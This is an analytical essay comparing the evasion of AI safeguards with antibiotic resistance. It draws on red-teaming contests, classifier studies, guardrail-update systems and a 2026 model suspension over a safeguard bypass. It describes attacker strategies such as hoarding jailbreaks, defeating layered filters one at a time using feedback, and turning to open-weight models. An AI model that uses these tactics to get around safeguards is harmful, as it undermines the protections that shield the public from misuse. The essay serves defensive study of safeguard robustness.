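*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the organisers tried the successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses. One attack, with only the harmful task changed, worked on 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours in three Google models and on 33% in two models from other companies.

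The organisers also saved a selection of the strongest attacks and found that they worked on models that had not been in the contest, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. For most of the models tested, ten tries with the saved attacks were enough to cause a violation in nearly every scenario. Similarly, bacteria can already resist a new drug because they have met an older, related one.

Not every attack transfers between models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several model families, but also published 95 attacks that succeeded on the open-weight model Qwen and on no closed model. Gasmi and colleagues found that only 17% of their variations in wording succeeded more than 2% of the time in more than one model family. These findings may be compatible with the 2025 contest if transfer works mainly in one direction, because an attack that beats a well-defended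 model will often beat a weaker one, while an attack developed on a weak model may not work on other models.

### What a jailbreak costs in performance

Resistance can make a pathogen less fit, which slows its spread wherever the drug is absent. A jailbreak can have a cost as well, because the model may answer the forbidden question but answer it badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this cost as

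$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of a model that doesn't refuse the questions, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is the accuracy of the answers obtained by the jailbreak. A tax of 0.3 means the jailbroken model has lost 30% of its usual accuracy.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. In one version, they reworded school mathematics problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking the model to add up bombs. To check that the rewording had not spoiled a problem, they kept it only if the model could solve the same problem about something harmless, such as unicorns.

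Across eight jailbreaks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Jailbreaks that got past the refusals equally often sometimes had very different taxes, so attack success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful a jailbreak is.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on five sets of science questions, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Across the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied most on recall.

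These averages probably overstate how much accuracy a capable attacker would lose, because an attacker can choose the best jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. The closest competitor got past the classifiers 84% of the time on two of the three protected models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some other jailbreaks got past them at least half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

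Jailbreaks may reduce accuracy more on long tasks, in which one mistake can spoil the later steps. If a model kept 92.3% of its accuracy at each of ten steps, and every step had to succeed, its chance of finishing would fall by more than half. In a preliminary test of a multi-step task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. By contrast, OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced the model's score on long cybersecurity problems. The results differ partly because the 40% loss is an average over several jailbreaks, while OpenAI's result is for a single attack chosen for its strength. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of advanced models not count on a jailbreak making the model much less capable.

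The medical comparison also fails in a more basic way, because a resistant bacterium has the drawbacks of resistance in every host, whereas a jailbreak's drawbacks matter only when someone uses it. Attackers can keep a jailbreak with serious drawbacks for years and use it only when they have nothing better.

More capable models are more useful to anyone who jailbreaks them, but they don't seem to be much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent contest. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$), though with so few models, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. AISI attributes a safeguard's strength mostly to how much effort and money the developer puts into it. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the separate model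 that monitors it hasn't improved as well.

### Bans and restricted access

Antibiotic stewardship means giving antibiotics only to patients who need them and holding some drugs in reserve. It slows resistance by exposing fewer pathogens to each drug. Developers can likewise limit who may use a model, which reduces $n$. If a developer cuts attempts from a million a day to 10,000, the median time to a first success rises from 17 hours to 69 days, even though the safeguard is no stronger.

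But this assumes that the people who lose access are as skilled as those who keep it. In the earlier example with experts and amateurs, shutting out every amateur would raise the median only from 63 days to 69. A developer gains much more by shutting out skilled attackers. This is presumably why companies give only trusted users access to their most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that can quickly find software vulnerabilities, to a small number of organisations.

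Bans should be most effective against attacks that need many attempts. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an account lasts about 100 attempts. An attacker would then need around 7,000 accounts for an even chance of success against a safeguard with a $q$ of one in a million, but would probably succeed with the first account if $q$ were one in 50.

Monitoring has caught serious misuse. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that monitoring led Anthropic to a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The article also reports that experts doubt the approach because companies have to watch a huge volume of activity and are reluctant to ban legitimate users. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic faces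 a similar trade-off, since some untreated patients would have benefited from it.

Attackers who lose access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The closed model's safeguard then lasts longer, but the harm may happen anyway. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It therefore describes the main benefit of strong safeguards as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. On this view, a safeguard that will eventually fail can still be worth having if someone uses the extra time.

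### When many products rely on one safeguard

Doctors who prescribe the same drug to everybody give a resistant strain an advantage in every patient. AI developers may be creating a similar situation. According to The Spokesman-Review, all the leading companies build their safeguards with the same basic techniques. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that weaknesses shared between models create a risk of correlated failures across AI systems.

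Variety among safeguards could slow evasion. Suppose ten products each receive 10,000 attempts a day, and $q$ is one in a million. If they all use the same safeguard, a jailbreak that works against one works against all ten, and the median time until all ten fail is about 7 days. If each product has its own safeguard and no jailbreak transfers, the median is about 270 days.

This is the counterpart of a treatment mosaic. But the first of the ten products fails after a median of 7 days, and an attacker may need only one. A bacterium has to survive whichever drug its host takes, while a person who wants a forbidden answer can try all ten products and use the weakest. Variety therefore protects the products that haven't failed yet, but it does little to prevent harm that any one product could cause. It would help more against attacks on the products' users, such as prompt injections that steal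 their data, because each user is exposed only through the products they use.

### Where the comparison fails

Some differences between pathogens and attackers make evasion faster than resistance, and others give defenders an advantage that doctors lack.

| Feature | Pathogens and drugs | Attackers and AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of new methods | Random mutations and genes from other microbes | Deliberate attempts, which people improve after each failure |
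| Spread | Pathogens must multiply and infect new hosts | People can copy a method in seconds |
| Cost | The pathogen carries it in every host | The attacker pays it only when using the method |
| Choice of target | The pathogen meets the drug its host takes | The attacker can look for the weakest product |
| Visibility | Failed treatments and laboratory tests reveal resistance | A secret method may leave no public sign |
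| Repair | Doctors usually have to change the drug | The developer can change the safeguard for every user of a hosted model |

Planning matters most when an evasion needs several parts that are useless on their own. A bacterium that needs two mutations to survive a drug combination usually has to acquire them at nearly the same time. But an attacker can keep a method that failed, combine it with another months later, and practise on an open-weight model that no company monitors. Attackers can therefore get closer to success through a long series of failures, even though a record of successful attacks would show no progress.

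People can copy a jailbreak instantly, but they don't always do so. In the 2023 data, jailbreak families appeared on prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family, which began on Discord, took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found that its users had asked one another not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. Even this deliberately slow spread took far less time than the roughly six years resistant staphylococci took to become the majority in British hospitals, though reaching another platform is a much earlier stage than becoming the majority.

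Secrecy also biases the public record of jailbreaks. Doctors will eventually notice a resistant strain that spreads widely, because it will make patients ill despite treatment, but a jailbreak can stay hidden if few people use it. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't fix them before they can be used. If each use had a 1% chance of alerting the developer, someone who used a jailbreak ten times would have about a 90% chance of keeping it secret. If a thousand people each used it once, the developer would almost certainly find out. Public collections therefore contain mostly jailbreaks that people were willing to have fixed. The low success rate of shared jailbreaks in 2025, and the apparent ceiling on their complexity, may be poor evidence about the ones that skilled attackers keep to themselves.

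An AI developer can log every failed attempt to evade a safeguard and learn from it, whereas a doctor can't observe the millions of mutants that a drug kills. The developer can also change a classifier that attackers have just learned to evade, while a drug's molecule stays the same after bacteria have adapted to it.

The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying what affects the speed of evasion than for predicting how fast a particular safeguard will fail. Kennedy and Read's explanation of resistance concerns only pathogens, and neither of the two competition papers tests it on AI. Dziemian and colleagues found a proportional rise in successes, which supports one part of the comparison, the link between attempts and discoveries, but only for prompt injections over a few weeks. A fuller test would need the number of attempts and the date of the first working evasion for many safeguards,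 including unannounced evasions. Developers' logs could supply most of these figures, but they would also miss successful attacks that the developers' systems failed to flag.

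## How much protection do updates restore?

A developer that hosts its own model can repair a safeguard after someone evades it, which a doctor usually can't do with a drug. How much protection the repair restores depends on two lengths of time. Suppose a safeguard holds for $D$ days after an update and then stays open for $R$ days until the developer fixes it. If this cycle keeps repeating, the share of time for which the safeguard is open is

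$$\text{share open} = \frac{R}{D + R}$$

| Days it holds ($D$) | Days to fix ($R$) | Share of time open | Gaps in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 29% | 52, of two days each |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 7, of two days each |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5% | About 70, of six hours each |

Only the ratio of $D$ to $R$ affects the share, so a developer gains about as much from fixing evasions eight times faster as from a safeguard that holds ten times longer. Fixing evasions faster may be easier, because $D$ depends heavily on how many people attack the safeguard and how skilled they are.

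Safeguards that fail for similar shares of the year can still leave different risks. Someone who needs a single forbidden answer has ten times as many opportunities in a year with 70 short gaps as in a year with 7 long ones, but a six-hour gap is too short for someone who needs two days of continuous help.

### Evasions that stay secret or overlap

The response time $R$ starts with the first working evasion, but a developer can't start on a fix until it learns of the evasion. If attackers kept each evasion of the safeguard in the last row of the table secret from the developer for ten days, $R$ would be 10.25 days and the safeguard would be open for 67% of the time. But the developer's own records would show a safeguard that held for 15 days and took six hours to fix, and so was open for only 1.6% of the time.

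The formula also assumes that attackers find one evasion at a time. If five separate evasions each go through their own cycle, and each is open for 5% of the time, then at least one is open for

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 \approx 23\%$$

of the time. Overlap of this kind seems realistic, since AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones.

### How the influenza vaccine keeps up with the virus

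Influenza is the best-known disease for which health authorities update a vaccine on a schedule. Laboratories around the world collect samples from patients all year and track how the virus is changing. Experts convened by the World Health Organization recommend strains for the next northern winter each February and for the next southern winter each September. Manufacturers then need about six months to make the vaccine, most of which they grow in hens' eggs.

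The virus keeps changing during those months. In the winter of 2014–15, H3N2 was the dominant type of influenza in the US, and most H3N2 viruses had drifted away from the strain in the vaccine. Researchers estimated that vaccination cut the risk of a doctor's visit for influenza by only about 20%, compared with 40% to 60% in a typical well-matched year. A vaccine strain can also change while it grows in eggs, so the vaccine may match poorly even if the experts chose the right strain.

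The experts have to predict which strain will spread because reacting would take too long. If they waited until December to see which strain was making vaccinated people ill, the new vaccine would arrive in June, after the northern season had ended. An AI developer can often retrain a classifier within days, so it can wait for a real attack and train on that. The update then matches the attack, but it does not undo the harm attackers caused before the fix.

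Developers also predict attacks to some extent. OpenAI, for example, uses an automated search to look for jailbreaks before attackers find them. Predicting influenza has one advantage over this, because the virus can't find out what the experts chose, whereas people who attack a classifier can test the new version and look for whatever it still misses.

### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of an attack a developer needs to respond to it. At the time, attackers had publicly broken even some of the strongest new defences within hours of release. The researchers proposed repairing defences quickly as an alternative to building one that withstands every attack.

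Researchers tested six known jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each protected by an input classifier. They then gave the defence a few successful jailbreaks from each strategy and measured how often new attempts succeeded.

In all five repair methods compared, a language model first takes an observed jailbreak and writes many similar ones aimed at other harmful requests, up to a thousand per strategy. The most effective method retrains the input classifier on these imitations along with harmless messages. After one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for variants the classifier had not seen. Much of the gain came from the imitations. Without them, the retrained classifier still let through an average of 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with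 about 1.3% with a thousand imitations per strategy.

If an attack originally worked half the time, a 240-fold reduction would make it work about once in 480 attempts, and a 15-fold reduction about once in 30. Needing 30 attempts may not hinder an attacker much unless the developer also bans accounts. The variants were modifications of the same six strategies, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against a new strategy. It also measures speed in examples rather than hours, and its models and attacks are now old.

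After retraining, the classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages from real ChatGPT users. But the retraining data included messages from the same collection, and the original classifier was probably not trained on any. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the increase was so small. Because the classifier was retrained on all six strategies together, the experiment can't show whether a later update would make it worse at detecting an earlier strategy.

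Peng and colleagues describe when quick repair would work in practice. The developer has to notice new jailbreaks early, which is easier if most of the people who find them mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Each failure must also do little damage, and they consider quick repair inadequate on its own if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### Whether updates erase older lessons

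Training a network on new examples can weaken what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in a small guardrail, a classifier that screens messages before they reach the main model. They developed the guardrail with Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs an AI assistant for its customers.

The guardrail measures how far each message lies from the examples in its training data. If the distance is above a threshold, it flags the message as a possible new attack and adjusts a small part of itself. In a test on 1,050 jailbreak messages of ten types, this check flagged 992. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary messages.

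The researchers then measured how many updates the guardrail needed to reach its best performance on each type of jailbreak. The median was two, although the slowest type needed 38. Each update used a single message and took 0.6 seconds. LlamaGuard, a larger guardrail from Meta, needed a median of four under the same procedure. The researchers used only messages that the distance check had already caught, so these figures leave out the jailbreaks that are hardest to react to.

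After the updates, the guardrail's F1 score on ordinary messages was 85% to 86%, almost the same as before. When the researchers adjusted the whole network instead of a small part, the score was only 80%. The F1 score falls both when a classifier misses harmful messages and when it flags harmless ones, so these results don't show how often the guardrail wrongly blocked requests. The ordinary messages also didn't include harmless ones in the unusual formats the guardrail had just learned to block.

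The evidence that an updated guardrail still blocks older attacks is weaker. In the main experiment, the researchers reset the guardrail before each new type of attack, so they couldn't test whether it kept its protection against earlier types. They also updated one guardrail on all ten types in sequence, and it blocked every test attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that it retains protection against earlier attacks. As they describe the procedure, though, they tested each type right after its own update and not again later, so a guardrail that stopped blocking the first type by the time it learned the tenth could have received the same score.

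### A guardrail that retrains in a day

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update the guardrail it sells to customers.

When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Some of the harmless ones closely resemble the harmful ones, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking everything that looks similar. The system selects the examples that are hardest for the current guardrail, along with some easier ones, and adds them to the examples from earlier rounds. It then retrains the guardrail from its original base model on the whole collection, and releases the new version only if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and the score on each older threat has dropped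 by no more than five points.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on the remaining threat because the language models that write the training examples were weak in the language involved, and staff took over.

If the 15 threats arrived evenly, a new one appeared about every four days. By the formula, the guardrail would then have been vulnerable to the latest threat roughly 17% to 25% of the time, compared with 42% to 94% under the manual process.

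The true shares must be higher, because timing starts only when staff confirm a threat. One part of the system searches customer traffic for unfamiliar topics but sends staff only groups of at least 30 messages, so a harmful topic that comes up 20 times might never lead to an update.

Ming and colleagues also tested each version of the guardrail on threats it had not yet been trained on. The last of the six threats was a jailbreak technique. Five updates aimed at other threats raised the F1 score on this technique only from 58 to 69, and the sixth update, which targeted it, raised the score to 97. Updates did carry over to published attacks of the same kind that the system had not been trained on, where the final scores were between 92 and 97. An update of this type therefore closes the gap it targets but does fairly little to delay the next one, so it shortens $R$ much more than it lengthens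 $D$.

The updates reduced wrongful blocking of harmless requests, at least for the two threats where Ming and colleagues report these errors separately. Before its update, the guardrail wrongly blocked 67% of harmless messages that resembled one jailbreak technique, and afterward it blocked 1.7%. For harmless requests about gambling, the rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. After the sixth update, the guardrail still scored above 96 on all five earlier threats. Only one of its scores on six general safety tests ended lower than it started. That score dropped about three points partway through but finished a quarter of a point down.

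AdaptiveGuard did much worse on some of the same threats. Its F1 score on misinformation about territorial disputes was 19 because its distance check flags unusual messages and these looked like ordinary text, so it never started an update. Ming and colleagues were comparing AdaptiveGuard with a rival system that Sangfor sells, on data from Sangfor's customers, so the exact scores deserve some caution. But the failure follows from AdaptiveGuard's design.

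Fixed schedules cause a different kind of delay. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for newly published attacks at an interval its operator chooses. With a weekly search, an attack is public for an average of 3.5 days before the system finds it. If the safeguard holds for five days after each update, this delay alone would leave it open to attack 41% of the time. The search also can't find unpublished attacks.

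### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a rare case in which the dates of the release, the response to an evasion and the return to service are all public. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

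On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, even inside the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. While the model was offline, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

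The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the Amazon report. Variants may well get through more often, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

The suspension kept everyone, not only attackers, off the model for 19 of the 22 days between its release and its return. The formula doesn't count this loss of access, and a developer can always reduce the open share to zero by switching the model off.

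The length of the gap depended on a government order as well as on engineering. Even if Anthropic had finished the classifier in a day, it could not have restored full access until the government lifted the controls. The company doesn't say when the classifier was ready, so the 19 days don't measure how quickly it can repair a safeguard. Without the order, Anthropic might have kept the model in service while it worked on the fix, because it didn't regard the bypass as serious.

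### The dispute over severity

Anthropic bases this view on tests of other models. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic concludes that the technique worked only on requests within its "safety margin", which are probably harmless.

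At least one outside expert also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic had shared the report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, and she said the response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The comparison with other models is good evidence about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about the most someone else could have obtained with the same technique, which is presumably what a government would worry about. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

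Anthropic argues that such disputes are hard to settle because the industry has no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor determines the level by adding up scores on four criteria. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if the developer will need a long time to fix the weakness, but may not lower it.

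A jailbreak that lets attackers do no more than their existing tools allow scores zero for capability gain and automatically gets the lowest severity level, even if it is public and easy to use. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would probably get that level. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

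The scale could help developers fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. But Anthropic calls it an early draft, and its ratings depend heavily on which existing tools an assessor counts. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were its own. If widely available models can already do something harmful, a jailbreak that gets the same result adds little danger, but those models may need better safeguards too.

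### Models that updates don't reach

Attackers can keep an old copy of an open-weight model after the developer releases a corrected one. For that copy, $R$ has no end, so the safeguard protects people only until the first evasion, and the share of time it is open approaches 100%.

One possible answer is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, in which someone trains the downloaded model further on their own data.

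Old versions of closed models can also miss updates. Developers often keep them running for businesses that have built products on them, and refusals trained into the newest model don't protect the older ones. A company that runs its own copy of a guardrail has to install each update itself. The UK AI Security Institute says safeguards are stronger on some systems than others partly because companies choose which systems get their most advanced ones.

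If 10% of copies never receive updates and have a known weakness, and the rest are open to attack 5% of the time, the average copy is open 14.5% of the time. For an attacker who can find an outdated copy, though, that copy is open all the time. Outdated copies are usually less dangerous than the newest model, because older models tend to be less capable.

### What a delay is worth

Safeguards can give defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when defenders know about or anticipate a dangerous capability and ends when malicious people can make practical use of it. AISI expects any such buffer to run out eventually, because the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly. As the cost falls, it becomes steadily harder to ensure that every model with that capability has good safeguards.

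In the meantime, governments can strengthen their rules and defenders can use the same capability. The buffer begins when defenders first anticipate the capability, so testing a model earlier lengthens the buffer, as a stronger safeguard does.

Open-weight models limit how long the buffer can last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If a closed model's cyber safeguard held for fourteen months, attackers could probably get similar help from an open model for at least the last seven, so the safeguard would prevent little harm in those months.

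A few months of protection can still be enough against some harms. Anthropic illustrates its severity scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, and imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find it. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. A safeguard against that request would have been most valuable before defenders could find and patch the flaw.

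## Does a second layer slow evasion?

A developer who adds a second safeguard hopes it will catch what the first one misses. The best-known image of this idea is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, in which each barrier between a hazard and a patient is a slice of cheese with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and that the hazard harms the patient only when holes in all the slices line up. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each overlook one dangerous dose in 100, and their lapses are unrelated, only one dangerous dose in a million gets past all three.

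Sharma and colleagues cite Reason's model in support of their classifiers, none of which they expect to be perfectly robust on its own. But Reason's model is about chance failures. A wrong dose gets past a pharmacist by accident, whereas an attacker may search for the weakness in each layer. How much a second layer slows evasion therefore depends on what attackers can learn about each layer and whether the layers have the same weaknesses.

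### A million attempts or two thousand

Suppose an input filter and an output filter each independently let through one attack in 1,000. If the system tells the attacker only that an attempt failed, the attacker has to get past both filters at once. The chance of that is one in a million, so the attacker needs about a million attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for either filter alone.

Now suppose the attacker can tell which filter blocked each attempt. The attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get past the input filter. By keeping the part of the attack that worked and varying the rest, the attacker gets past the output filter after about 1,000 more. The total is about 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000,000.

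In general, if there are $k$ layers and each lets through a share $p$ of attacks, the average number of attempts is

$$\text{blind: } \frac{1}{p^k} \qquad\qquad \text{one layer at a time: } \frac{k}{p}$$

| Layers | Blind attacker | Attacker who solves one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000 |

Each new layer multiplies a blind attacker's work by 1,000 but adds only 1,000 attempts for an attacker with feedback. Most real attackers are probably somewhere in between. The figure of 2,000 assumes that a change made to pass the output filter doesn't undo the change that got past the input filter. If the two changes work together only one time in ten, and the attacker starts again after each failure, the total rises to about 20,000, still far below the million attempts a blind attacker needs.

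Feedback also affects how well bans work. If each blocked attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker who needs 2,000 attempts with feedback would lose about 20 accounts, while one who needs a million without it would lose about 10,000. Few people could create 10,000 accounts without being noticed, but 20 may be manageable.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

The calculations so far assume that the two filters fail independently. Suppose instead that each filter misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 1%. But if the output filter misses 60% of the attacks that the input filter missed, the share that gets past both is

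$$0.10 \times 0.60 = 6\%$$

Out of 1,000 attacks, each filter still misses 100, but 60 of these get past both. A blind attacker therefore needs about 17 attempts on average, compared with 10 against one filter and 100 against two independent ones. A developer who tested each filter separately would not notice the overlap, because each still catches 90% of attacks.

In this example, the developer would be better off with a weaker output filter that makes different mistakes. If it missed 30% of all attacks, independently of the input filter, only 3% would get past both.

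Reason's work suggests one cause of such overlap. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes his distinction between active failures, which are errors by frontline workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed designs. A latent failure can weaken several layers at once. For example, if a developer's policy omits a type of harmful request, and the developer uses that policy to train both the model's refusals and its classifiers, the model and the classifiers may all miss that type of request.

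### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

The best public evidence on what each layer contributes comes from tests of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of their red-teaming prompts against versions of the model with different safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Average attempts for one success |
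|---|---|---|
| None | About 16% | 6 |
| Refusal training | About 14% | 7 |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 50 |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 200 |

The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three in four of the rest. Together they raised the average number of attempts from 7 to 200. To tell how much the two classifiers' mistakes overlap, one would also need to know how many of the attacks the output classifier misses on its own.

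The red-teamers had written these prompts to beat the complete system. Many had reworded their questions so heavily to avoid the classifiers that even an unguarded model gave a useful answer only 16% of the time. Because the prompts were not designed to defeat refusal training in particular, 14% probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed against refusals alone.

The automated test mentioned earlier, which used a later version of the classifiers, supports that suspicion. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only refusal training and 4.4% of the time once the company added both classifiers. The classifiers reduced attack success by a factor of about 20 in this test and 28 in the other, despite very different starting rates. Both tests used attacks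 prepared in advance, so neither measures how quickly an attacker who learned from each failure would succeed.

#### The private programme

Sharma and colleagues also ran a private programme in which people could change their attacks as they went. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine got it to answer more than six. When full detail was required, none got it to answer more than five.

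This result is strong, but the prototype refused too much ordinary traffic to be sold, about 44% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Attackers therefore had to get forbidden answers past classifiers that also blocked many harmless requests. The programme also had no comparison group attacking a model protected by refusal training alone, so it can't show how much the classifiers lengthened the search.

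#### The public trial

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a classifier-guarded model from February 3 to 10, 2025. The trial had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first level, which suggests that Anthropic counted only people who passed it, and that more had tried.

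Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline one. If participants spread their work evenly over the week, they had spent roughly 2,600 hours before anyone passed every level. However, Anthropic didn't announce cash prizes until February 5, so some of the most skilled people may have started late.

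Anthropic argues that the trial made evasion easier than it would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the trial, although in normal service it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. On the other hand, the trial lasted only a week, and people who had a jailbreak may have preferred to keep it secret.

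Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later summarised this testing as a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. Participants in the private programme found none, so the summary presumably refers to the public trial.

### The 2026 successor

In the next version of its safeguards, Anthropic found that replacing two layers with one can improve protection. After further testing found attacks that each of the 2025 classifiers rated harmless, Cunningham and colleagues tried replacing both with one exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. They then built two systems that used less computation. In each, a fast check passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate check.

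The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
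| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found less than half as many weaknesses per query in the exchange classifier as in the pair it replaced. They found the fewest per query in the final system, and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming it.

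These counts are small, so luck could explain some of the improvement. If the final system were no better than the 2025 design, testers would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The search times are also less impressive than the rates. Testers took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in the final system, compared with 100 hours to find the only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier.

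One group's failure to find a jailbreak is only limited evidence about what other testers could do. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the system that combined a small classifier with a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A later automated search by Zhu and colleagues also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on nearly all of its test questions.

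#### Why two stages are not always two layers

Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage systems don't work like a layered defence, because the second stage sees only what the first stage flags. An attack succeeds if it avoids being flagged or if the second stage clears it. Suppose the first stage fails to flag 2% of attacks, and the second stage clears 10% of those it receives. The share that gets through is

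$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10 = 11.8\%$$

Using two stages is slightly worse than running the second stage alone on everything, but it costs less, and a developer can spend the savings on a better second stage. The model's trained refusals are still a separate layer, because an attack has to get past them too.

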